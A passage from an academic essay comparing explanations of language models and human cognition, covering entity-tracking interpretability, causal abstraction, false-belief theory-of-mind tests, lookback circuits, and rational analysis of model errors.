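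Kim and Schuster therefore filled the boxes at random from a list of 100 nouns, so that a model could not rely on what usually goes where, and left out operations that empty a box regardless of its contents. To rule out copying from the two worked examples in the prompt, they ran a version in which the test used different objects and wording from the examples. They also made versions that were harder to solve by matching words. In one, an operation moved "the contents" of a box without naming them. In another, the text mentioned "the guitar" when there was a red one and a blue one, and a model could tell which was meant only from the current state of the boxes. Their baseline was a program that guessed up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

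GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated a box's initial contents regardless of what had happened to the box. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the box. But on the two harder versions, its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations increased.

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of program code, and Kim and Schuster suspected this had helped, since writing code requires keeping track of variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal tested this in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) by comparing pairs of open models that differed only in extra training on code. The extra training clearly helped the larger Llama 2 models but hardly helped the smallest. The best model they tested correctly answered 64.9 per cent of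 questions where at least one operation had affected the box.

These scores are now out of date. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that Llama 3.1 70B, itself a 2024 model, scored 91.5 per cent after one operation and 55.3 per cent after seven. The models also had to answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. According to *WMIP* (2026), three models from 2022 rose from near chance to between 53 and 85 per cent on a similar task about swapped objects when they could write out their reasoning first.

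A model that gets these questions right might keep a record of every box and update it at each operation. Or it might do nothing about Box 6 until the question mentions it, and then gather whatever the text said about that box. These are two functional analyses of the same capacity, and either would produce the right answers.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching can help to choose between such analyses. It takes three runs of the network:

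1. Run the model on a first prompt, which puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The model predicts "document".
2. Run it on a second prompt, which puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and asks about Box C. The model predicts "computer". Save the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the output of some chosen attention heads with their output from the second run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.

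If the prediction in the third run is still "document", the chosen heads probably do not carry what distinguishes the two questions. If it changes to "computer", they carry the answer itself. If it changes to "cross", which neither prompt produces in a normal run, the heads may carry the position "third in the list", because the cross is the third object in the first prompt.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap twice, once in the network and once in an algorithm that someone thinks the network follows. Suppose the algorithm has two steps:

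P = position in the list of the box in question

O = object at position P

P is 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. Running the algorithm on the first prompt with P forced to 3 gives "cross". If the network also predicts "cross" after the matching swap, the two agree on this intervention. Researchers repeat this over many pairs of prompts and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

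Causal abstraction generalises the idea into a definition of when an algorithm is a true description of a network. It is the test that Geiger and colleagues applied to the small circuit of gates, and in symbols it reads

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units, with no overlap between groups. Trained networks rarely meet this condition. In one that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, a search for separate groups of units failed, but it succeeded after a rotation of a layer's vector space, which describes the same activations along different axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow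 a translation of this kind before the grouping, and leave open which translations to admit.

### A circuit for looking things up

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues used patching to find out how Llama 7B, an open model from 2023, answers questions about boxes. Each prompt described seven boxes and then asked what was in one of them, with no operations in between.

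To find the heads involved, they used path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. They scored each path by how much the replacement changed the probability p of the right answer:

score = (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

A path that lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5. Starting at the output, Prakash and colleagues picked the heads with the most negative scores, then looked for the heads that most affected those, and so on backwards. This gave 90 heads, and they dropped the ones that added less than 1 per cent to the circuit's performance, which left 72. In the order in which information passes through them, the heads do the following:

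| Where the heads work | Where they take information from | What they pass on | Evidence for what they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box label in the description | The clause around that label | Information about the clause | Attention pattern only |
| The box label in the question | The same label in the description | The position of the right object | Swaps between prompts |
| The last word of the prompt, middle layers | The box label in the question | The position of the right object | Swaps between prompts |
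| The last word of the prompt, later layers | The object at that position | The object itself | Swaps between prompts |

The swaps worked as in the example with the cross. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of the heads in the middle two rows, the model tended to name the object whose place in the list matched the second prompt. So the model finds the apple in Box F largely by the apple's place in the list, much as the two-step algorithm does.

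They then measured how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers. They replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over many prompts, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt. With only the circuit's 72 heads intact, the model answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly, the same as with all its heads intact, so the circuit's "faithfulness" (the ratio of the two scores) was 1.00. Random sets of 72 heads got almost none right, and guessing among the seven objects would get 14 per cent.

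That figure is less complete than it looks because it compares only totals. Two systems that each get 66 per cent of the questions right could both be right on as few as 32 per cent of them. Prakash and colleagues also left all the feed-forward blocks in place, so the circuit explains how information moves between words but not how the blocks transform it. None of the three kinds of swap revealed what information the heads in the first row carry. Millière and Buckner warn that attention patterns are far too weak a basis for conclusions about how information flows through a network.

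A larger limitation is that nothing moves in these prompts. When Kim and colleagues gave Llama 7B the original boxes task, it answered 97.9 per cent correctly for boxes that no operation had affected and 4.3 per cent for boxes that at least one had. The circuit therefore explains how the model looks something up in a list, which is part of entity tracking, but not how a model would keep track of things as they change.

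### When the contents change

Tang and colleagues, who include Kim and Schuster, took up the missing part by training probes on the activations at the last word of the prompt in CodeLlama 13B. The probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question about 90 per cent of the time, but they could tell which of the seven boxes held an object mentioned in the text less than 30 per cent of the time. The researchers found no sign that the model keeps a record of all the boxes or works through the operations one after another from layer to layer. It seems to gather the relevant information once it reaches the question. Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

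When a sentence removes the jar from Box 2, the model's activations at the word "jar" carry a mark that makes the model less likely to name the jar later. When Tang and colleagues erased this mark, the model named the jar again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box label had no such effect, so the model treats the jar as gone from every box rather than just from Box 2. This causes no errors in the original task, because no two boxes hold the same kind of object.

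This analysis made predictions about prompts that the original task did not include. Suppose the hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, which does not contain it. The hat should still be in Box 3. CodeLlama 13B wrongly left it out in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark corrected about two thirds of the smaller model's errors. When the text said to remove an object and then put it into another box, the smaller model failed to name the object 62 per cent of the time and the larger model only 1 per cent, so the larger model must have another way to track the order of operations.

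CodeLlama 13B performs poorly in this setting, giving a fully correct answer only 12.6 per cent of the time after one operation, even when empty boxes are excluded. Tang and colleagues traced its mechanisms on cases it got right, but the confirmed predictions are still good evidence that they found something the model uses.

### How readers do it

Explanations of how humans track entities start from entries that people open and update. In the 1970s the linguist Lauri Karttunen proposed that a phrase like "a car" can set up a discourse referent, which later words can pick up. "It is red" makes sense after "She has a car" but not after "She doesn't have a car", because only the first sentence sets up a referent. Psychologists say that readers also build a situation model, which represents the situation a text describes rather than its words. If someone takes the only key out of a box, a reader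 knows that the box is empty even though the text never says so. In vision research, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs similarly proposed that people open a temporary "object file" for each thing they see and update it as the thing moves. All three accounts are functional analyses, which divide tracking into opening, changing and consulting an entry without identifying the neurons involved.

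Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, had 48 people read short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving one to three objects among containers such as a drawer and a basket. Readers had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer a question about an object's location. When they had to supply the location themselves, they got 87.2 per cent right on the simplest stories and 65.0 per cent on the most complex. Each step up in complexity cut the odds of a correct answer by about a third. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so story length alone does not explain the decline. These figures exclude people who scored below 50 per cent, seven of the 48 on this version of the task, so they probably overstate the average reader's accuracy somewhat.

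We would expect this decline if readers maintain a situation model with limited capacity, but also if they remember a few sentences and work out the answer when asked. Tang and colleagues had to choose between the same two explanations with the boxes, and accuracy alone does not settle the choice for people either.

Drożdż and Heilbron gave the same stories to language models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right at every level of complexity. The very small Pythia 410M matched people on a version with two continuations, only one of them consistent with the story. That version is easier than it sounds, because in some of the published examples the wrong continuation takes the object from a container the story never mentioned. Smaller models also did worse as the stories became more complex, just as people did. The reason is probably different, since a model's attention heads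 have access to the whole story while it answers. Kim and Schuster point out that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and report that they had no trouble with the boxes themselves when they could reread it.

### Whether the test is too easy to pass

Causal abstraction gives a way to check Cummins's requirement that structures realise the simplest capacities. For each variable in the algorithm, the network must contain something that, when changed, changes the outcome as the algorithm implies. In Llama 7B, finding the position and fetching the object come close to meeting this condition, but reading the clause does not yet.

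But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be any function, then under fairly weak conditions every network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers. The main condition is that the network's layers keep different inputs distinct. Roughly, a complicated enough translation can itself do the computing that is attributed to the network. It can recover the whole prompt from the activations, work out what value the algorithm's variable should have, and find activations that lead to the required output.

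Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They tested untrained language models with random weights on a task that requires naming the right person at the end of a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". With a flexible translation, the models agreed with the algorithm on 100 per cent of interchange interventions. In trained models, a simpler translation was enough. This suggests that training puts something in the model to find, but it does not establish how simple a translation has to be before we should believe it.

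Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and keep their definition. In their view, a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. An explanation should also help predict what the system will do with new inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to do that.

The work on boxes meets this criterion fairly well. Prakash and colleagues swapped the output of whole attention heads, which are components of the architecture rather than products of an elaborate translation. Tang and colleagues used simple linear probes, and their account predicted errors on kinds of prompt that nobody had tried. However, linear probes could have missed a record of all seven boxes stored in some nonlinear form, so the evidence that the models keep no such record is weaker than the evidence for the removal mark.

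Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. They usually relate brain activity to a model's variables through linear functions. Geiger and colleagues report that some researchers find these functions too permissive and others find them too restrictive.

### Comparing the explanations

The explanations of entity tracking in human readers and in language models have the same form. Both divide tracking into simpler capacities, and the explanation of the models also identifies parts that carry out some of these. The explanations may still differ in content, if readers update as they read and the models do so only when they reach the question.

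Only some of the same methods work on both people and models. Both can read the same stories and answer the same questions. But nobody can have a person read a story twice from exactly the same starting point with one component's activity exchanged, and this kind of intervention revealed the removal mark. Neuroscientists do intervene on brains, but less precisely, and here that difference determines which questions researchers can answer.

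Researchers hold explanations of language models to a stricter standard than explanations of human minds. A situation model counts as a good explanation if it fits the pattern of readers' mistakes. Researchers expect a circuit to also pass intervention tests and, preferably, to predict mistakes nobody has seen yet. Under Cummins's requirement, the human explanation would count only as a sketch.

Psychologists and language model researchers overlap least in their aims. Psychologists study tracking to understand how people comprehend what they read. Prakash and colleagues wanted to know what further training changes inside a model. They found that Llama 7B became as accurate as a better model trained on arithmetic when they copied the output of that model's final group of heads into it. Tang and colleagues wanted to predict failures and repair them.

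## Theory of mind: false-belief tests for children and models

Following a story takes theory of mind, because readers have to know where things actually are and where the characters think they are. Psychologists have often tested this ability in children with false-belief tasks, the first of which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child says where Sally will look for it. Three-year-olds usually choose the box, where the marble is. Keller and Eisenmann put the development of theory of mind between the ages of four and six, and by then most children choose the basket. In another version, the child sees that a container has unexpected contents, such as sweets in a crayon box, and says what somebody who has not looked inside will think it contains.

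A child who just reports the facts will get false-belief questions wrong, so psychologists take a right answer as evidence that the child can represent someone else's belief. But the tasks may be hard for reasons other than belief. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik gave preschoolers a version without any false belief, in which someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the child says where it is in the photograph. Preschoolers had trouble with this too. Neuroscientists later used the same control with adults in brain scanners, and in 2026 researchers gave it to language models.

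### Kosinski's test and its revisions

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that the 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of 40 false-belief tasks, and that a January 2022 version solved 70 per cent, matching six-year-olds. After reviewers asked for changes, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) used a test that was much harder to pass without following the story.

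In one task, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam reads the label without looking inside, and the model completes a sentence in which she tells a friend what she has found. In three control stories, Sam's belief is true because she looks into the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin she trusts tells her to ignore the label. Each of the four stories also has a version with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the resulting eight stories has one prompt about the bag's contents and one about Sam's belief, and a model solves the task only if it completes all 16 prompts correctly.

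GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved 90 per cent of the tasks in their original form, 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20 per cent once the controls also counted. GPT-4 fell from 95 to 75 per cent. The published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same design and totals and again compares GPT-4 to six-year-olds. *Making sense of transformer success* instead puts GPT-4 level with seven-year-olds and GPT-3.5 with three-year-olds, but under the final scoring GPT-3.5 falls below the average for three-year-olds.

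The ages are only a rough guide, because studies of children rarely use such strict scoring. If a model's errors were independent, it would have to get about 98 per cent of the prompts right to solve 75 per cent of the tasks (0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75), and about 90 per cent right to solve 20 per cent (0.904¹⁶ ≈ 0.20). Real errors probably cluster in the harder stories, but the calculation shows how a modest difference in accuracy on the prompts can look like a gap of several years in children's development.

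### Altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed two of Kosinski's original stories in four ways each. One is the story about the bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Each change gives the character a true belief, or at least removes the reason for a false one, but GPT-3.5 still strongly preferred the answer that was right for the original story.

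| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | John thinks the cat is in the basket's replacement, a glass chest | 94% |
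| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

The wording of the question also affected the answer. When the prompt said that Sam was delighted with the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, the model favoured popcorn by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman first reported the opposite, then traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt.

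Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it has not learned to multiply, rather than giving it 99 per cent. Kosinski replies that eight chosen failures don't show how often a model fails, and that a model may get the transparent-bag story wrong because it doesn't understand transparency. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested possible explanations by changing that story a little at a time. Their results partly support Kosinski, because the models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it.

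Ullman also assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave such stories to 757 people, who failed on half of them. GPT models also did poorly. Some of the stories may just be confusing. In the one with the phone call, Mark tells John what is about to happen, but the story still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

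### People and models on the same tests

Strachan and colleagues tested 1,907 people, along with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. People and models were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints and at explaining stories about things such as misdirection. It did worse than people on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible just after Jill has bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer to this kind of question is no in every story. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, did better than people on this test.

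Both results were misleading. GPT-4 nearly always made its mistakes by saying the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. They then wrote stories in which the speaker probably did know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly, but LLaMA2-70B answered much as it did when the story gave no clue either way. LLaMA2-70B seems to have scored well on the original test because it tended to say the speaker didn't know, while GPT-4 could apparently draw the inference but didn't commit to it. Independent evidence of this kind is needed before attributing a failure to performance rather than competence.

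Later results are just as uneven. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. Their program writes stories with many entrances, exits, messages and moved objects, and searches for ones that models get wrong. GPT-4o was right 9 per cent of the time on these stories, and Llama 3.1 70B was never right. But a study published in 2026 found that GPT-4 performs at an adult level on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. In Decrypto, a 2026 test based on a communication game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know, language models did worse than people and also worse than simple programs that compare word vectors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better on Sclar's stories.

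### What a decomposition would look like

These studies measure a capacity and show when it fails, but they do not divide it into simpler capacities. *Making sense of transformer success* describes two accounts from psychology that do.

According to theory-theory, people rely on a tacit body of knowledge about how minds work. Applied to Sally, this might go as follows:

1. Sally saw the marble in the basket and did not see it move.
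2. People go on believing what they have seen until they learn otherwise.
3. So Sally believes that the marble is in the basket.
4. People look for things where they believe them to be, so she will look there.

According to simulation theory, people need little knowledge of this kind, because they can use their own minds as a model:

1. Imagine putting the marble in the basket and leaving.
2. Set aside what one knows about the move.
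3. Decide where one would look.
4. Expect Sally to do the same.

In hybrid accounts, people understand others partly by applying a theory of how minds work and partly by simulating them. A three-year-old who chooses the box may not yet know that beliefs can be false, as the theory account suggests, or may be unable to set aside what they know about the marble, as the simulation account suggests. The ordinary task cannot distinguish between these explanations, whether a child or a model takes it.

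The second explanation may not apply to models. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people find the task hard because they must suppress their own perspective, and that a model without one may not face this difficulty. Few studies of models test between the two accounts. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers, and most of that work relies on false-belief tests. Pi and colleagues come closer to doing so, because the inference they found missing, from seeing to knowing, is the sort of principle that theory-theory says people use. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) offers a more explicit decomposition. To predict what Sam believes, a system records the information she has had access to and gives more weight to credible sources, so a trusted friend's word overrides the label. This is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense, and one could test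 it on both people and models.

### Whether the test measures the same thing

The same score on a false-belief test may mean different things for a child and a model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving models human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions for a particular population, and the scores may lose their meaning outside it.

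Sühr and colleagues use a standard model in which the score on question i depends on an underlying trait ξ:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here α_i is a constant, ε_i is noise, and λ_i, the factor loading, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. For a question that works for people, α might be 0 and λ might be 1. On Strachan's original faux pas questions, a respondent who says "she didn't know" to every story has an α of 1 and a λ of 0, and so gets full marks whatever the value of ξ. LLaMA2-70B seems to have answered in nearly this way.

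A test has measurement invariance if people or systems with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group g they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

We can compare two groups' scores as measurements of one trait only if the test measures that trait in the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues apply this mainly to personality questionnaires, where models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Unlike those questionnaires, false-belief tasks have right answers, and Kosinski's true-belief controls catch a model that always predicts the character will be wrong. Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task, and takes this as a sign that a single ability drives both. But there were only 11 models, ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so general skill with language could produce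 the same correlation.

A defender of the tests can reply that psychologists already face this problem with infants and animals, who cannot explain their answers either. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, note that these researchers rule out simpler explanations one at a time and build a case from converging evidence. They recommend the same for models, including tests for associative learning. This seems like good advice, but it only partly answers the objection. Before any testing, we have less reason to expect processes like ours in a transformer than in an infant, who will normally grow into an adult with a theory of mind, or in a chimpanzee, whose brain has much in common with ours.

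Another response is to build tests specifically for models. Sühr and colleagues call for this but do not offer a finished test. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, recommends "computational analogs", which would keep the role a psychological concept plays in a theory while allowing for a different mechanism. Sclar's generated stories and Decrypto are steps towards such tests, since their designers made them with language models in mind. Lin also lists the kinds of evidence that bear on construct validity (whether a score can be interpreted as intended), including evidence about the process behind the answers. Models may produce an answer by a different process from the one the test assumes, which Lin counts against them. But researchers can inspect that process more fully in a model than in a child.

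### How a model finds out what Bob believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models track characters' beliefs. Its methods are similar to those of an earlier study, also led by Nikhil Prakash, of how Llama 7B looks up the contents of boxes. Existing tests did not let the researchers change one element of a story at a time, so they wrote their own stories. In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The correct answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is "beer". For the cup, it is "unknown", unless the story says that Bob can see what Carla does.

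Three models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly both with and without the sentences about who can see whom. The main experiments use one of these models, Llama 3 70B, which got 95 per cent right without those sentences and 92 per cent with them. Llama 3.1 8B got 72 per cent right without them and 31 per cent with them.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to the coat and gives the other half to its owner, and matching the halves later finds the coat. In the model, the numbers are "ordering IDs", which record whether a character, object or drink comes first or second in the story:

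1. At the word "beer", the model stores the IDs of Bob and the bottle (both first) beside the ID of the drink (also first).
2. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their IDs to the last word of the prompt.
3. Attention heads match these copies to the stored ones and bring back the drink's ID. This is the binding lookback.
4. Later heads use that ID to find the word "beer" itself. This is the answer lookback.

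To test the last two steps, the researchers used interchange interventions. The original story mentions "beer" and then "coffee", and its answer is "coffee". Another story has new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, so its answer, "tea", comes first. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from this other story into the original. After layer 56 of the model's 80, this changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the activations already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently changed the answer to "beer", which neither story produces in a normal run. This is the expected result if the activations contained only the ID, which the model would then use to retrieve the first drink in the original story.

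For the earlier steps, the researchers plotted success rates layer by layer. Exchanging the stored information at the two drinks made the model name the wrong drink, most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Exchanging the IDs at the characters and objects had this effect only if the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. This also follows from the algorithm, since otherwise both copies of the IDs change together and still match.

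When the story says that Bob can see Carla, a third lookback seems to bring in what Carla knows. The interventions clearly show where it starts and what effects it has, but Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information it retrieves. They think it is Carla's ID.

This is a real decomposition, and it identifies components for most of the roles, as Cummins requires. But the ability it decomposes is narrower than theory of mind. Nobody in these stories moves anything, so a character is either right or ignorant and never has a false belief. The prompt also states that a belief forms only when characters "perform an action themselves or can observe the action". Theory-theory holds that people know principles like this tacitly, but because the prompt states this one, the experiments can't show whether the model would have supplied it. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the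 same lookbacks on BigToM, a test that does include false beliefs, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### Beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues asked whether models have machinery specifically for ordinary false beliefs. They compared three kinds of prompt. In the first, a character misses a change, such as a food truck moving to another street. In the second, the question is where a photograph shows the truck. The third is a short Python program. In it, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list that keeps its old values when the original changes, while `b = a` only gives the original a second name, so both change together.

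Researchers swapped the output of each attention head in Qwen2.5-14B between pairs of prompts and measured how far this moved the model towards the other answer. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. Another, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The effects of the first group were similar across the three tasks, with correlations of 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

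The signals were also partly interchangeable. The researchers added "out of date" signals to the heads they had picked out with the belief stories. The signal from photograph prompts changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from belief prompts did, and the signal from code had about three quarters of the effect. On questions about code, belief signals had only 36 per cent of the effect of code's own signal. Sahin and colleagues accept that the models may also have belief-specific circuits that the study missed, and their belief stories followed only three templates.

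The human evidence has mostly pointed the other way. As Sahin and colleagues summarise it, brain imaging consistently links reasoning about mental states to two regions, including the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear. This region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs, and many neuroscientists take this to mean that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Others have asked whether the difference reflects working memory demands. Brain stimulation provides some causal evidence. In 2010 Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the region in participants who were asked to judge other people's actions. The participants gave less weight to what the person acting had believed, and so judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently.

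The two systems may also keep track of different things. Activity in the temporoparietal junction reflects what someone believes but not whether the belief is true, whereas the model's first group of heads seems to register whether information is out of date but not its content. This comparison is tentative, because a scanner averages over very many neurons and a region that responds more to beliefs may still do a more general job. The preschoolers' difficulty with photographs as well as beliefs suggests that people also use some general mechanisms for these tasks.

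### How far the two explanations match

In this case, the continuity claim is best supported by the similarity in methods. Researchers have given the same stories to people and models, and they have used the false-photograph control on children, brains and transformers for the same reason. The interventions are much less alike. Researchers can use a magnetic pulse to show that a patch of cortex matters to judgements about belief, but they cannot use it to exchange one stored ID for another, and nobody has yet traced the steps by which a human brain gets from the story about Sally's basket to an answer.

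Whether the explanations match in form depends on which studies one compares. A child's false-belief score and GPT-4's have the same form, but neither is a functional analysis. Theory-theory, simulation theory and the lookback algorithm are all functional analyses. The lookback algorithm is the most complete, because only it also identifies the parts that carry out most of its steps, but it is still the same kind of explanation. The claim that language models and human minds are explained in the same way therefore still holds, but its support comes from these analyses rather than from the false-belief scores that *Making sense of transformer success* relies on.

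Many studies of models reuse false-belief tasks without the validation that psychologists expect of a test for people. But, as with entity tracking, an explanation of a model's answers has to pass intervention tests that no account of children's theory of mind has undergone.

The aims differ too. Psychologists want to know how people come to understand each other and why some find it hard. Kosinski wanted to know whether theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone designing it, which is close to a developmental psychologist's question. Prakash and colleagues hope that knowing the mechanism will help detect deception that a model's output does not reveal.

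## Errors and inferences explained by the problem a system was shaped to solve

The lookback algorithm describes how a language model gets from a story to an answer about what Bob believes, but it does not explain why a network trained on text should make some mistakes rather than others. To explain that, researchers can start from the problem the system has adapted to. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, call this purposive explanation and contrast it with mechanistic explanation, which cites a system's internal causes. For example, biologists explain a nest purposively when they say that it keeps eggs safe. *Making sense of transformer success* omits this strategy, although researchers have applied it to both people and language models.

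Such explanations are meant to explain why a system has the features it has, which Cummins thought functions could not do. They therefore need some process, such as evolution, learning or training, that fitted the system to the problem.

### Anderson's six steps

Around 1990 the psychologist John R. Anderson developed a version for human thought and called it rational analysis. It assumes that people's behaviour comes close to the best possible solution to some problem. Applied to memory, its six steps are:

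1. State the goal. Memory should make information available when people are likely to need it.
2. Model the environment. The probability p that someone will need an item depends on when and how often they have used it before.
3. Assume as little as possible about the system's limits. Anderson assumed that people search items one at a time, at a cost C for each.
4. Derive the best behaviour. If retrieving an item brings a gain G, people should stop searching once pG < C.
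5. Compare this with what people do.
6. Refine the analysis and repeat.

Anderson adapted his model of the environment from studies of library loans. It implies that need falls with the time t since an item's last use:

p = A t⁻ᵏ

If k is 0.5, people are half as likely to need something they last used four days ago as something they last used yesterday. Lael Schooler found a curve of this shape in the *New York Times*, where the probability that a headline mentioned Saddam Hussein fell as the days since the last mention increased. Forgetting should follow a curve of the same shape, and in many experiments it does, though psychologists dispute whether this holds for individuals or only for averages. In one experiment, people memorised strings of digits, and the experimenters varied how often a test followed each delay. The forgetting curves shifted towards the pattern of testing but did not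 match it exactly.

Rational analysis can also make an apparent error look sensible. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that every card with an A has a 2 on its other side. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but about 4 per cent of people choose those two, while 46 per cent choose the A and the 2. Chater and Oaksford argue that people reason as they would outside the laboratory, where most events are rare. Suppose the rule is that a falling saucepan clangs. Someone who hears a clang learns something by looking for a saucepan on the floor, but someone who hears nothing learns little by looking, because there would hardly ever be one there. So when events are rare, turning over the 2 is more informative than turning over the 7. The analysis predicted that people would choose differently if the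 events were common, and later experiments confirmed this.

### Why a text predictor favours probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied Anderson's approach to language models. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is text from the internet, and the limits are those of a neural network. When a model answers a question, its task amounts to finding the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

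P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how probable the output is in general. In a task with only one right answer, the second factor should not matter, because every wrong answer has a fit of zero. But a network rarely learns the fit perfectly, and whenever it gives a wrong answer a fit above zero, it will be biased towards the more probable text.

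A shift cipher illustrates this. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, 13 in the case of rot-13. One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model decoding it gives "owl" a fit to the coded text of 0.9 and "own" a fit of 0.1, but finds "own" 50 times as probable at the end of such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.9 for "owl" and 5 for "own", so the model will prefer "own", which is what GPT-4 wrote. McCoy and colleagues analyze the problem that the model solves, which is Marr's first question. They leave open how the model solves it, and do not claim that it calculates these two factors.

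They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores, with figures for counting from Ku and colleagues.

| Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Jumbled words: 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | Result is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Result is jumbled: 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | 30 letters: 97% | 29 letters: 17% |
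| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |

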